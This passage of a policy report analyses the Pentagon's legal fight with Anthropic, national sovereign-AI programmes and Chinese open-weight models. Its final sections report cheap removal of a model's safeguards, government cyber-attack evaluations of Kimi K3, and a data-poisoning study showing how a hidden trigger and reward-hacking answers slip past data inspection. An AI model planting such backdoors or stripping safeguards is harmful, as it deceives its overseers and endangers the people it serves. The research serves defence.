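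The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company rejected its terms. The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this argument. But the two limits had applied throughout Anthropic's work for the Pentagon, including while officials were vetting and praising the company. The refusal can explain why the Pentagon wanted a different supplier, but not why it tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic.

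Judge Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. The law required officials to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but the record contained no such analysis. Pentagon rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling also leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude through ordinary procurement decisions.

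The D.C. Circuit's view of notice is hard to reconcile with its 18 August decision on Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". By Judge Lin's account, the court held that Hesai should have had a chance to respond before the listing became final. The 2018 Act allows an agency to delay notice when an urgent national-security interest requires immediate action. But the Pentagon had been negotiating with Anthropic for months and planned to keep using Claude for up to six more months, so it probably had time to ask for a reply.

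Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. According to the Clearinghouse, she disagreed about whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the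 case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and they don't show how often the court refuses such requests.

For now, the designation under the 2018 Act stands, so Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon work despite its victory in California. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case.

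### Who should set the limits

The best argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but they can't remove Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government. After Judge Lin's ruling, he argued that a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on shouldn't keep control over lawful uses of its product (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

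Company limits are also hard to apply in practice, because terms such as "mass surveillance" have unclear boundaries and a commander can't wait for a company's lawyers to interpret them. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. If a military system used models from five companies, each with its own limits and each requiring a call for exceptions, the strictest company could hold up the whole operation.

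The first argument for Anthropic's limits is reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a model that reviews drone footage mistakes one in every 500 civilian lorries for a missile launcher. Out of 10,000 lorries, it would misidentify 20. If people check every target and catch 90% of the errors, two remain. If the system fires without a check, it fires on all 20. A contract that allows "any lawful use" doesn't specify how many errors are acceptable. The developer may also know about weaknesses that the buyer hasn't found.

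But the Pentagon also knows things Anthropic doesn't, because it tests Claude on tasks that resemble its own operations and Anthropic can't see how the military uses the model afterwards. It would make more sense for them to combine their knowledge before a new use begins than for the Pentagon to seek permission during an operation. For example, they could agree that Claude won't select targets without human approval until both have tested it on that task and its error rate has stayed below an agreed limit. Once the Pentagon had met that condition, it wouldn't need to ask Anthropic during an operation.

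This solution works less well for surveillance, because better accuracy could make mass surveillance more intrusive. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Congress should decide what the law allows, and this supports the Pentagon's view that a company shouldn't have the final say. Until Congress acts, though, "any lawful use" leaves the decision largely to the agency that wants to do the surveillance. A supplier's refusal is then a second check, but a weak one, because Anthropic can't see whether the Pentagon complies.

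Such a check also depends on what other suppliers accept. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised these concerns. His January policy requires developers that sell AI services to the Pentagon to accept its "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, reportedly including a "safety layer". In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater", but he was criticising a direct competitor. A technical safeguard could restrain the military more than a contractual promise that the developer can't enforce. But under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, built-in restrictions can also be evidence of a supply-chain risk, so a developer that accepts the Pentagon's clause could still be designated one.

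The Pentagon had less drastic ways to protect itself. It could have kept a tested version of Claude while it moved to another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. The presidential memorandum of 5 June deals more directly with the danger of a remote shutdown. Neither measure would have barred Anthropic from working as a subcontractor, and the government says such a bar is necessary. Judge Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors. Those rules also give an American company a chance to answer the accusations before it loses the work.

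## National AI programmes and their foreign dependencies

When the Pentagon ran Claude on a closed network, Anthropic couldn't switch it off. Other governments want similar security for their hospitals, tax offices and armies, so they are paying for domestic data centres, models and datasets, usually under the name "sovereign AI". Most of these programmes began before the American order of June 2026, which withdrew two models worldwide, but the order gave governments another reason to continue them. The programmes give states more control over some layers of the AI stack, but states still depend on foreign suppliers, mostly American, for the others.

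### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a public list of national AI projects. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the list grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets three tests for including a project. The government must have committed itself in a document such as a contract or law, and must contribute resources such as money, land or computing time. The project must explicitly aim to serve the country's security, economy or culture. It must also involve substantial work on computing infrastructure, a model or a dataset, which means at least $2 million of government funding for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. If the budget isn't public, CNAS's researchers judge the scale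 from other evidence. The index excludes the United States and China, as well as routine purchases of commercial AI services.

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* classifies 59% of national AI projects as infrastructure, 32% as models and 9% as data. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. About half of all infrastructure and model projects therefore have a disclosed American partner. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of infrastructure projects.

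The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between the April and August editions, but this may not mean that countries are becoming more self-reliant, because the index probably undercounts foreign suppliers. CNAS's method treats a company as a partner if a project critically depends on its technology, even without a formal partnership. Yet the entry for A.X K1, a South Korean model, lists only South Korean partners, although its developers trained it on more than 1,000 Nvidia chips. The entry for a Spanish health-computing project doesn't specify the chips.

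The index also counts a $250,000 dataset and a $3.5 billion cloud as one project each, so these shares are a poor guide to investment. Disclosed investment is far more concentrated than projects are. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of it, and the ten largest investors for about 90%. These totals mix money already spent with plans governments have only announced.

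Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of about 90% for the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier models also comes from CNAS. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute report, gives the split as about 75% American and 15% Chinese. The two estimates aren't independent, because both use data from the research group Epoch AI, in CNAS's case an analysis from June 2025. Both also count machines by location rather than ownership, so an American company's data centre in Frankfurt counts as German. American companies' share is therefore probably higher than the American share by location.

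### Five programmes, layer by layer

The table draws mainly on Woodward and Rogoyski, Tanner and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*. GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing.

| | Energy | Chips | Data centres and cloud | Models | Reported money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Cheap and plentiful | Imports American designs | G42, a state-aligned company, owns sites; American companies operate much of the capacity | Falcon, Jais and K2 Think; imports frontier models | About $148 billion since early 2024, at home and abroad |
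| Saudi Arabia | Cheap and plentiful | Imports them on American terms | Runs its own government cloud; the state-backed company HUMAIN plans 2,200 megawatts | ALLaM and other Arabic models | More than $100 billion planned for HUMAIN |
| EU | Industrial power costs about twice the American price | Imports AI chips; makes essential chipmaking machines | Public "AI factories"; relies on American clouds | Mistral's models | Aims to mobilise up to €200 billion |
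| India | Reliability is a constraint | 38,000 GPUs in the national facility, all from American firms | Public facility, plus Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds | Sarvam and BharatGen | About $1.2 billion for the IndiaAI Mission |
| Japan | Relies on imports | Makes chipmaking equipment; gets AI chips through global supply chains | Public supercomputers and subsidised domestic cloud | Fugaku-LLM and other Japanese models | One of the two largest disclosed totals in CNAS's index |

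The figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the programmes. The Emirati figure includes investments abroad, the European figure is a target, and the Indian figure is a government budget for one programme, which doesn't include the more than $5.5 billion that Indian AI firms have raised.

The UAE has the most money for its size and has used it to get close to the frontier of American AI. It is building a campus for up to five gigawatts of computing, and G42 develops Arabic models that anyone can download. The UAE first tried to work with both American and Chinese suppliers. In 2023, the Biden administration put it on an export-restrictions list because of its ties to Chinese technology companies, and the UAE then reduced its reliance on them. Joshi concludes that this deepened its dependence on Washington. The UAE has gained some leverage by hosting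 American supercomputers and investing in American firms.

Saudi Arabia follows a similar plan but already has more control over its government cloud, DEEM, which a state agency runs. The agency offers the Arabic model ALLaM on DEEM alongside commercial tools such as IBM's. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) describes this as combining local control over data and inference (running a trained model) with foreign technology where it is useful.

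The EU imports more than 80% of its technology stack, according to Tanner and colleagues, and uses about 20% of the world's microchips while making 9%. The EU plans "gigafactories", computing centres that would each hold about 100,000 AI chips. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, an American computing centre, already has about 550,000.

Europe has one chokepoint in the Dutch company ASML, which dominates the market for the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Song and colleagues argue that a country can gain influence across the whole stack by becoming indispensable at one layer, and ASML is the best European example. But Europe would find it hard to use this leverage, because cutting off chipmakers would eventually reduce the supply of chips it needs.

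India controls more of the upper layers. Its government runs national systems for digital identity and payments and supports Sarvam, whose models are meant to cover all 22 national languages. Rural patients can use Sarvam's technology to book appointments and consult doctors. Many of them access it through WhatsApp, which Meta owns, so even a locally built service can depend on a foreign company to reach its users.

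Japan has concentrated on keeping a domestic fallback while continuing to buy from abroad. It pays for public supercomputers, subsidises domestic GPU clouds and supports open-weight Japanese models. Unlike the UAE, it isn't trying to get as close as possible to the American frontier. Song and colleagues think Japan's own machines and models could keep operations running if foreign access failed, though Japan would still need imported energy to power them.

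### Why American law can still reach a local data centre

If the hospital's country builds a national data centre and moves the scheduling agent there, American law may still affect the agent through the company that runs the data centre, the developer of the model, and the supplier of the chips.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can require an American cloud company to hand over data it controls, including data stored abroad. The company can challenge the order in court. Encrypting the hospital's files in storage helps, but the waiting list normally has to be decrypted for the model to work on it. American authorities could also order the company to stop serving certain customers, wherever its machines are.

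American export rules cover advanced chips of American design even when a company in Taiwan makes them, and the rules can still apply after the sale. A licence may restrict who can use the chips or where the buyer can send them. If the US government refused further licences, a country's existing chips would keep working, but the country would struggle to replace or add to them.

The effects depend on the arrangement:

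| Arrangement | Could American authorities get patients' data? | Could they stop the agent quickly? | Could they restrict new chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company runs the centre and hosts an American model | Yes, by ordering the company to hand over data it controls | Yes | Yes |
| A local company runs the centre, but the agent calls a model in America | Yes, if the developer keeps the requests | Yes | Yes |
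| A local company runs the centre and its own copy of an open-weight model | Harder, unless the company also falls under American jurisdiction | Probably not | Yes |

Abu Dhabi's government is spending $3.54 billion on a "sovereign" AI cloud and wants sensitive data to stay in the emirate. Oracle provides and operates the cloud, which uses more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. In a similar 2024 partnership between G42 and Microsoft, the UAE owns the physical infrastructure through G42, but Microsoft has operational control and handles compliance under an agreement between the UAE and US governments. Keeping data in Abu Dhabi makes it easier to apply Emirati law to the data, but Oracle and Microsoft remain subject to American law.

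National data centres can be worth building even though, as CNAS concludes, they only replace dependence on American clouds with dependence on another layer of the American technology stack. A cloud company can cut off a customer within hours, whereas a chip embargo takes effect over months or years as machines wear out and demand grows. A hospital could use that time to find another supplier.

### Control over training and control over inference

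Governments often announce data centres without saying whether they are for training models or running them. Training and running models give different kinds of control at very different costs. The figures below come from Woodward and Rogoyski. Those for smaller programmes are rough orders of magnitude, and some of the frontier figures rest on consultancies' estimates.

| Aim | What the state pays for | Approximate cost |
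|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | One final training run in 2027 | More than $1 billion |
| Keep training at the frontier | A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, using 130–180 megawatts | $3–5 billion, before replacements |
| Control inference | Domestic machines for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Adapt models to national needs | Further training of an existing open-weight model | Under $10 million per model |
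| Judge and operate models | Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

A state might, for example, spend $100 million on inference machines, $20 million on adapting four models and $30 million a year for three years on testing and staff. The total would be $210 million, about a fifth of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. The state would still need money for electricity and new machines, but it wouldn't have to match the leading companies' spending every year.

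The cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, a state that can match a $100 million run today would need about $1.4 billion to stay at the frontier three years later (100 × 2.4³). By then, repeating the original result would take only about $4.4 million of computing (100 / 2^4.5), even without cheaper chips, because better methods halve the computing required about every eight months. The eight-month figure comes from research published in 2024, so the rate may have changed.

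A determined state can build a model that would have been impressive a few years ago. CNAS counts 21 national projects to train models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Smaller models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model outperformed one of Meta's models at that task.

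For most public services, a state does better to spend its money on control over inference. If the hospital's country runs the scheduling agent's model on its own machines, it decides who can see the requests, when to install a new version and whether to keep the service running during a foreign dispute. It still doesn't learn how the developer trained the model, and it can't rule out hidden faults. Singh and Sengupta add that control can weaken after launch as operators install updates and connect outside services, so the state needs people who can test each change.

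Inference capacity alone is less adequate for cyber defence. Checking logs and prioritising software repairs don't require the best model, but attackers may have a better model than the defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a domestic model that lags behind the frontier as "a floor, not parity". A state with good inference capacity therefore still has reason to negotiate access to foreign frontier models.

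### Why allies built their own satellites

Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis. That decision helps explain why promises of access don't satisfy even close allies. Russia revived its system, GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Together these projects cost tens of billions of dollars, although GPS was free and usually worked well.

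Europe's decision made sense because an ally's interests are most likely to diverge from Europe's during a crisis. A later American president can withdraw access that the current one promises. Woodward and Rogoyski think the problem is worse for AI, because the models are controlled by private companies with obligations to shareholders and creditors. Those companies have a commercial reason to keep serving foreign customers, but a government order overrode it in June 2026.

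Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, offers only limited support for the idea of building a European copy of frontier AI. A navigation satellite can do the same job for many years, and a receiver remains useful even if a rival system is slightly more accurate. A frontier model can fall behind within months, so a European copy would need continual reinvestment. Galileo also took a long time to build, and didn't begin initial services until December 2016. If a state's frontier AI programme took as long, the technology would change several times before the programme finished.

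Data centres for critical services, national-language datasets and testing institutes are closer to Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, because they stay useful for longer and give a state something to fall back on. If the United States wants to discourage more expensive duplication, publishing clear rules on when it can cut off allies would help. CNAS similarly recommends making access to American AI more predictable.

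### A formula for how open to be

Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity, try to turn this choice into mathematics. They imagine a planner who values both national control and the benefits of foreign technology. Openness, O, runs from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full participation in international networks. The planner tries to maximise

W = aS + (1 − a) g ln(1 + kO) − LpO

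S measures national control over data, computing, models and norms (including local languages and values), and a is the weight the planner gives it. The middle term is the benefit of openness, whose size depends on g, while k sets how quickly the gains shrink as openness increases. For example, a tenth foreign supplier might add far less than the first. The last term is the penalty for exposure, where p is the penalty per unit of openness and L is the country's sensitivity to risk.

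To find the best level, the planner compares the benefit of a little more openness with its cost. The extra benefit is (1 − a)gk/(1 + kO), which falls as O rises. The extra cost is always Lp. At the best level the two are equal:

(1 − a)gk/(1 + kO) = Lp

Multiplying both sides by 1 + kO, dividing by Lp and solving for O gives

O = (1 − a)g/(Lp) − 1/k

If the answer is below 0, the planner chooses 0, and if it is above 1, the planner chooses 1.

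Suppose a = 0.5, g = 1, k = 4, p = 0.8 and L = 1. The best openness is then 0.5/0.8 − 0.25 = 0.375. If the country becomes twice as sensitive to risk, so that L = 2, the best openness falls by more than four-fifths, to 0.5/1.6 − 0.25 = 0.0625.

Singh and Sengupta conclude that complete isolation and full openness are rarely best, but their formula doesn't establish that. With the other numbers unchanged, full openness is optimal under the formula when L is 0.5 or less, and complete isolation is optimal when L is 2.5 or more. Whether a country falls between those points depends on values that nobody has measured. They apply the model to India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE but don't estimate L, p, g or k for any of them.

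Singh and Sengupta say the Gulf governments give national control a high weight, which reduces openness in the formula. If a rises to 0.8 in the example, the best openness is zero. The paper recommends an intermediate level of openness partly because security agreements can reduce exposure. If such an agreement halved p to 0.4, openness would rise to 0.25. This calculation is a useful way to think about the agreement between the American and Emirati governments, but someone would have to show that the agreement halves the risk.

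A deeper problem is that the model treats openness and national control as separate, so changing O has no effect on S. But a country that downloads an open-weight model becomes both more open to foreign technology and more in control of inference. Suppose each unit of openness also added 0.4 to S. The planner would gain an extra 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from each unit, so the net penalty for exposure would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. The best openness would then be 0.5/0.6 − 0.25 = 0.583, instead of 0.375. Renting a closed model through a foreign cloud might have the opposite effect, so a single number for openness hides the most important choice, which is between these two ways of using foreign models.

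The model also omits how other states respond. If several countries closed their research networks and cut the benefit, g, from 1 to 0.6, the best openness for the remaining country would fall from 0.375 to 0.125. By becoming less open, it would in turn make openness less valuable to others. A supplier can respond too, perhaps by demanding political concessions once a customer is dependent. Exposure would then do more harm than the planner expected when it signed the contract.

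Singh and Sengupta argue that governments should spend on data and computing together, because either is of little use without the other. In their model, the contribution of the two to a country's control over AI models depends on their product. A country that scores 0.8 for computing and 0.1 for data gets 0.08, while one that scores 0.45 for both gets about 0.20, even though both pairs of scores add up to 0.9. They suggest that India keep its public GPUs busy more than 75% of the time and link more than 40% of booked hours to Indian-language datasets. These targets would expose idle machines, but a government could meet them by running work of little value.

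### Managed interdependence or self-sufficiency

Tanner and colleagues, Joshi, and Song and colleagues all recommend that countries diversify their foreign dependencies through some form of managed interdependence. Song and colleagues advise governments to build domestic capacity for inference before capacity for training, and to negotiate several years of guaranteed access to frontier models. Neighbouring countries could bargain together for lower prices and reserved computing time.

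Joshi's main example is a deal that India and the UAE announced in February 2026 and formalised in May. G42 and its partners will build one of India's most powerful AI supercomputers, using Emirati money and chips from the American company Cerebras. Indian rules will govern the system and require data to stay in India. India gets computing power it would otherwise have to finance itself, and the UAE gets a position in a huge market.

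Under the deal, India no longer relies only on its own budget or on American cloud companies for this capacity. But G42 plans a network of facilities that it builds, owns and operates for governments, and India is the first to join. India may therefore need G42's cooperation to keep the machine running, and both need American chips. An American restriction on the UAE could affect the machine even if the United States had no dispute with India. Indian law governs the data, but India would be more secure if it had the right to take over operations in an emergency and enough trained staff to do it.

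The argument for fuller self-sufficiency starts from the fact that a country buying from three American companies still depends on one foreign government. Guaranteed-access contracts can't override an American export order. Countries that never train their own models may also lose the people who know how, and would then be unable to start when they needed to. CNAS reports that more governments are training models from scratch because they worry that foreign providers may cut them off.

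China is the best evidence that a large state can greatly reduce its dependence on foreign AI technology. After the United States restricted its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, China invested in domestic chips such as Huawei's Ascend and in models that need less computing. Tanner and colleagues now class it as a leader at every layer of the AI stack, although Song and colleagues judged in January that its chip supply chain was still less mature than the American-aligned one. Few countries could copy this approach, because China already had large technology companies and a huge protected market before the controls began. Even the United States depends on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories.

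A country that uses only domestic AI also gives up some benefit every day if the domestic system is worse. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it. Suppose a foreign model would bring a public service 100 units of benefit a year and a domestic one 70. Using only the domestic model would lose 30 units every year. Using only the foreign model would lose about 5 units (100 × 18/365) if an order like the one in June cut it off for 18 days. Switching to the domestic model during the interruption would reduce that loss to about 1.5 units (30 × 18/365), but the service would have to pay to keep the fallback ready.

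On these numbers, relying only on the domestic model makes sense if interruptions would total more than about 110 days a year. The average is misleading for a service such as emergency triage, where people could die if the system were down for a single day. A long embargo would also change the calculation. These are reasons to pay for domestic inference in critical services and keep enough researchers to train modest models, while using foreign systems for most other work. A government should build more domestic capacity if it expects to be an adversary of the United States within ten years than if it expects to remain an ally.

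Even ambitious European proposals don't aim for complete self-sufficiency. Supporters of EuroStack, a campaign for European digital infrastructure, want about €300 billion over ten years for shared capacity rather than a complete European AI stack. Shared capacity is probably the strongest case for self-reliance, because 27 countries can split costs that none could easily bear alone. They would have to agree on where to build and who gets priority in a shortage.

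### What portability and common standards add

Spreading dependencies across suppliers helps only if a customer can switch between them. In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) argues that common standards and portable data make switching cheaper, which gives governments more bargaining power. Belli proposes asking whether a programme increases a country's ability to make independent choices, reduces lock-in and stays open without creating new vulnerabilities. A "national" cloud that only one foreign company can operate would fail the test on lock-in.

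The speed of switching suppliers matters as much as the price. The June order lasted 18 days, so a fallback would have spared a ministry most of the disruption if it could move its services in two days, but would not have helped if the move took two months. Singh and Sengupta recommend writing exit terms into cloud contracts, running sensitive public services on domestic machines and keeping domestic alternatives for critical work. A government can most easily ask for exit terms before it signs, while suppliers are still competing for the contract.

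Portability between Amazon, Microsoft and Google gives a ministry good protection against a price rise or a failure at one company, but little against an American order that covers all three. Belli therefore wants governments to support new suppliers as well as standards. Switching chips is harder, because developers often write AI software for one company's hardware and would have to adapt it for another's.

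Open technology can also strengthen the dominant firms it was supposed to challenge. Belli points out that they can build freely available components into their own closed products, saving development costs and keeping most of the profit. A government that uses open software but has nobody who can inspect or modify it still depends on those who can. Without spending on maintenance and training, which is less visible than opening a data centre, the right to switch may be useless.

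Satellite navigation shows how well a duplicate system can work with common standards. In 2004, the United States and the EU agreed to make GPS and Galileo compatible, and many phones now use both. If one system fails, the phone can use the other without its owner noticing. AI models are harder to swap. Common protocols can connect a new model to the hospital's booking system, but two models may respond differently to the same instructions. The hospital could prepare by testing possible replacements in advance on several hundred past cancellations, each marked with the correct decision.

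## Chinese open-weight models in American and allied use

The cheapest replacement for an American model is often a Chinese open-weight one, and many American companies have already adopted such models for ordinary commercial reasons. A company that downloads the weights is free of the developer's control, but it loses the developer's help and still can't see what the model learned in training.

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warned that American businesses risked depending on Chinese open-weight models as rural phone networks once depended on Huawei. They recommended keeping the models out of federal work and sensitive infrastructure.

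### Why companies adopt them

Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on US servers. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The food-delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

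A company that downloads a model's weights must pay for computers but usually pays the developer no fee per request. It can also train the model further on its own records, as Airbnb did. American developers offer few good alternatives to the Chinese models. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

It is hard to tell how widely American and allied companies use Chinese open-weight models. Sales figures would miss Airbnb and DoorDash, which had paid no Chinese developer. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models, but a single download may serve millions of customers or only an afternoon's test. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey of start-up founders backed by the investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the companies that replied ran most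 of their live work on open-weight models. That figure covers models from every country, and Y Combinator opposes restrictions on open-weight models.

### What changes when a company runs the model itself

The developer of a hosted model can read customers' requests, withdraw the model and repair it. It can't do any of this to a copy that someone has downloaded and runs themselves. Hugging Face used its own copy of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion, and a government letter to Z.ai, the model's developer, could not have stopped it. Repairs are also harder with open weights. When Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Fable 5, Anthropic could add a stricter classifier for every user at once, whereas a developer of open weights can only publish a better version, which users have to install themselves.

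Whether users can run a model themselves also depends on its size. A model with eight billion parameters fits on one good graphics chip. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, so its weights alone need 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. Most K3 users will therefore rent it from a cloud company, which can log their requests, limit their use or cut them off. If the hospital in the earlier example did this, it would be outside the developer's control but would still depend on whoever owned the machines.

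The developer also keeps some legal power through the licence. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot released K3's weights under a custom licence. The House committees report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

The risks depend on who operates the model and how much anyone has changed it:

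| Risk | Service operated from China | Original weights hosted at home | Fine-tuned descendant hosted at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | The operator receives every request | The developer receives nothing, but the host may | As for the original weights; customers may not know who the host is |
| Remote control | The operator can change or withdraw the model at any time | The developer has none; the host can stop the service | The company that adapted the model controls updates |
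| Hidden behaviour | Possible, and an update can add more | Possible, but the weights stay the same, so earlier tests remain useful | Further training may remove it, leave it or add to it |
| Removable safeguards | Users can't reach the weights, though a jailbreak may work | Anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away | The company may have weakened them by accident |

A rule based only on nationality treats all three arrangements alike. The House committees accept that hosting a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. The Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, proposed in a July letter that the government set stricter requirements for models that a company in an adversary's jurisdiction still controls or operates remotely. The proposal would exempt publicly available weights hosted in the United States unless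 some foreign control, remote access or data exposure remained. This is a sensible way to address the first two risks in the table, but it does little about hidden behaviour, which comes with the weights wherever they are hosted.

Removing safeguards is cheap. The committees cite an assessment of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, in which an estimated $4,400 of work cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The danger is mainly to people an attacker might target, since a hospital using the model to fill appointments has no reason to remove its safeguards.

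### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

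| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run its own code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 24% and reached only step 11 of the network attack on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks, so an attacker wouldn't need to spend money removing them.

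These results are preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and its overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a route its designers had deliberately included. The evaluators also gave the model its first foothold. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate were 10%, an attacker who tried 20 similar networks would have an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰), though real defenders might notice the failures.

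The institutes also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. An ordinary criminal using a standard account would face those safeguards, and might get less help from a stronger closed model than from K3. The practical gap between K3 and the closed models is therefore probably smaller than the gap in the table.

The gap also narrowed quickly. By September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cyber security. The lag in their own example is about five months, so the more worrying change is that anyone can now download a model this capable.

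### Why isolation can't show that weights are trustworthy

A company can stop a downloaded model from sending data out by running it on machines with no internet connection, but this doesn't remove any backdoor the model has learned. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Inspecting the training data is one way to look for backdoors, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can fail even when the inspector has the data and tests it.

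Researchers told a small Qwen model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of these poisoned lists, none of which contained a word of German. A fresh copy of the model trained on only these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 harmless lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name, a model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no harmless ones, produced German at most 4% of the time.

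Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model, which an invented example can illustrate. Let *a* be the weight a model gives to the number task and *b* the weight it gives to the name. Suppose the task is the more prominent feature, so that the tendency to answer in German is 3*a* + *b* when both are present. The poisoned examples always contain both, so they require only that

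3*a* + *b* = 1

Many pairs of values satisfy this. Training tends to favour small weights, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.1. In an ordinary conversation that mentions Michael but has no number task, the tendency to answer in German is then only *b*, or 0.1. The harmless lists contain the task without the name and should not be answered in German, so they require 3*a* = 0. That makes *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so the name alone is enough to trigger German.

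The effect also extended to harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on answers that cheat to satisfy a grading program, each paired with an instruction asking only for a passing grade. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, close to the untrained model's rate. When harmless examples were mixed in, the rate rose to 15.7%, but only under that instruction. An inspector who tested the suspicious data by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly approve it.

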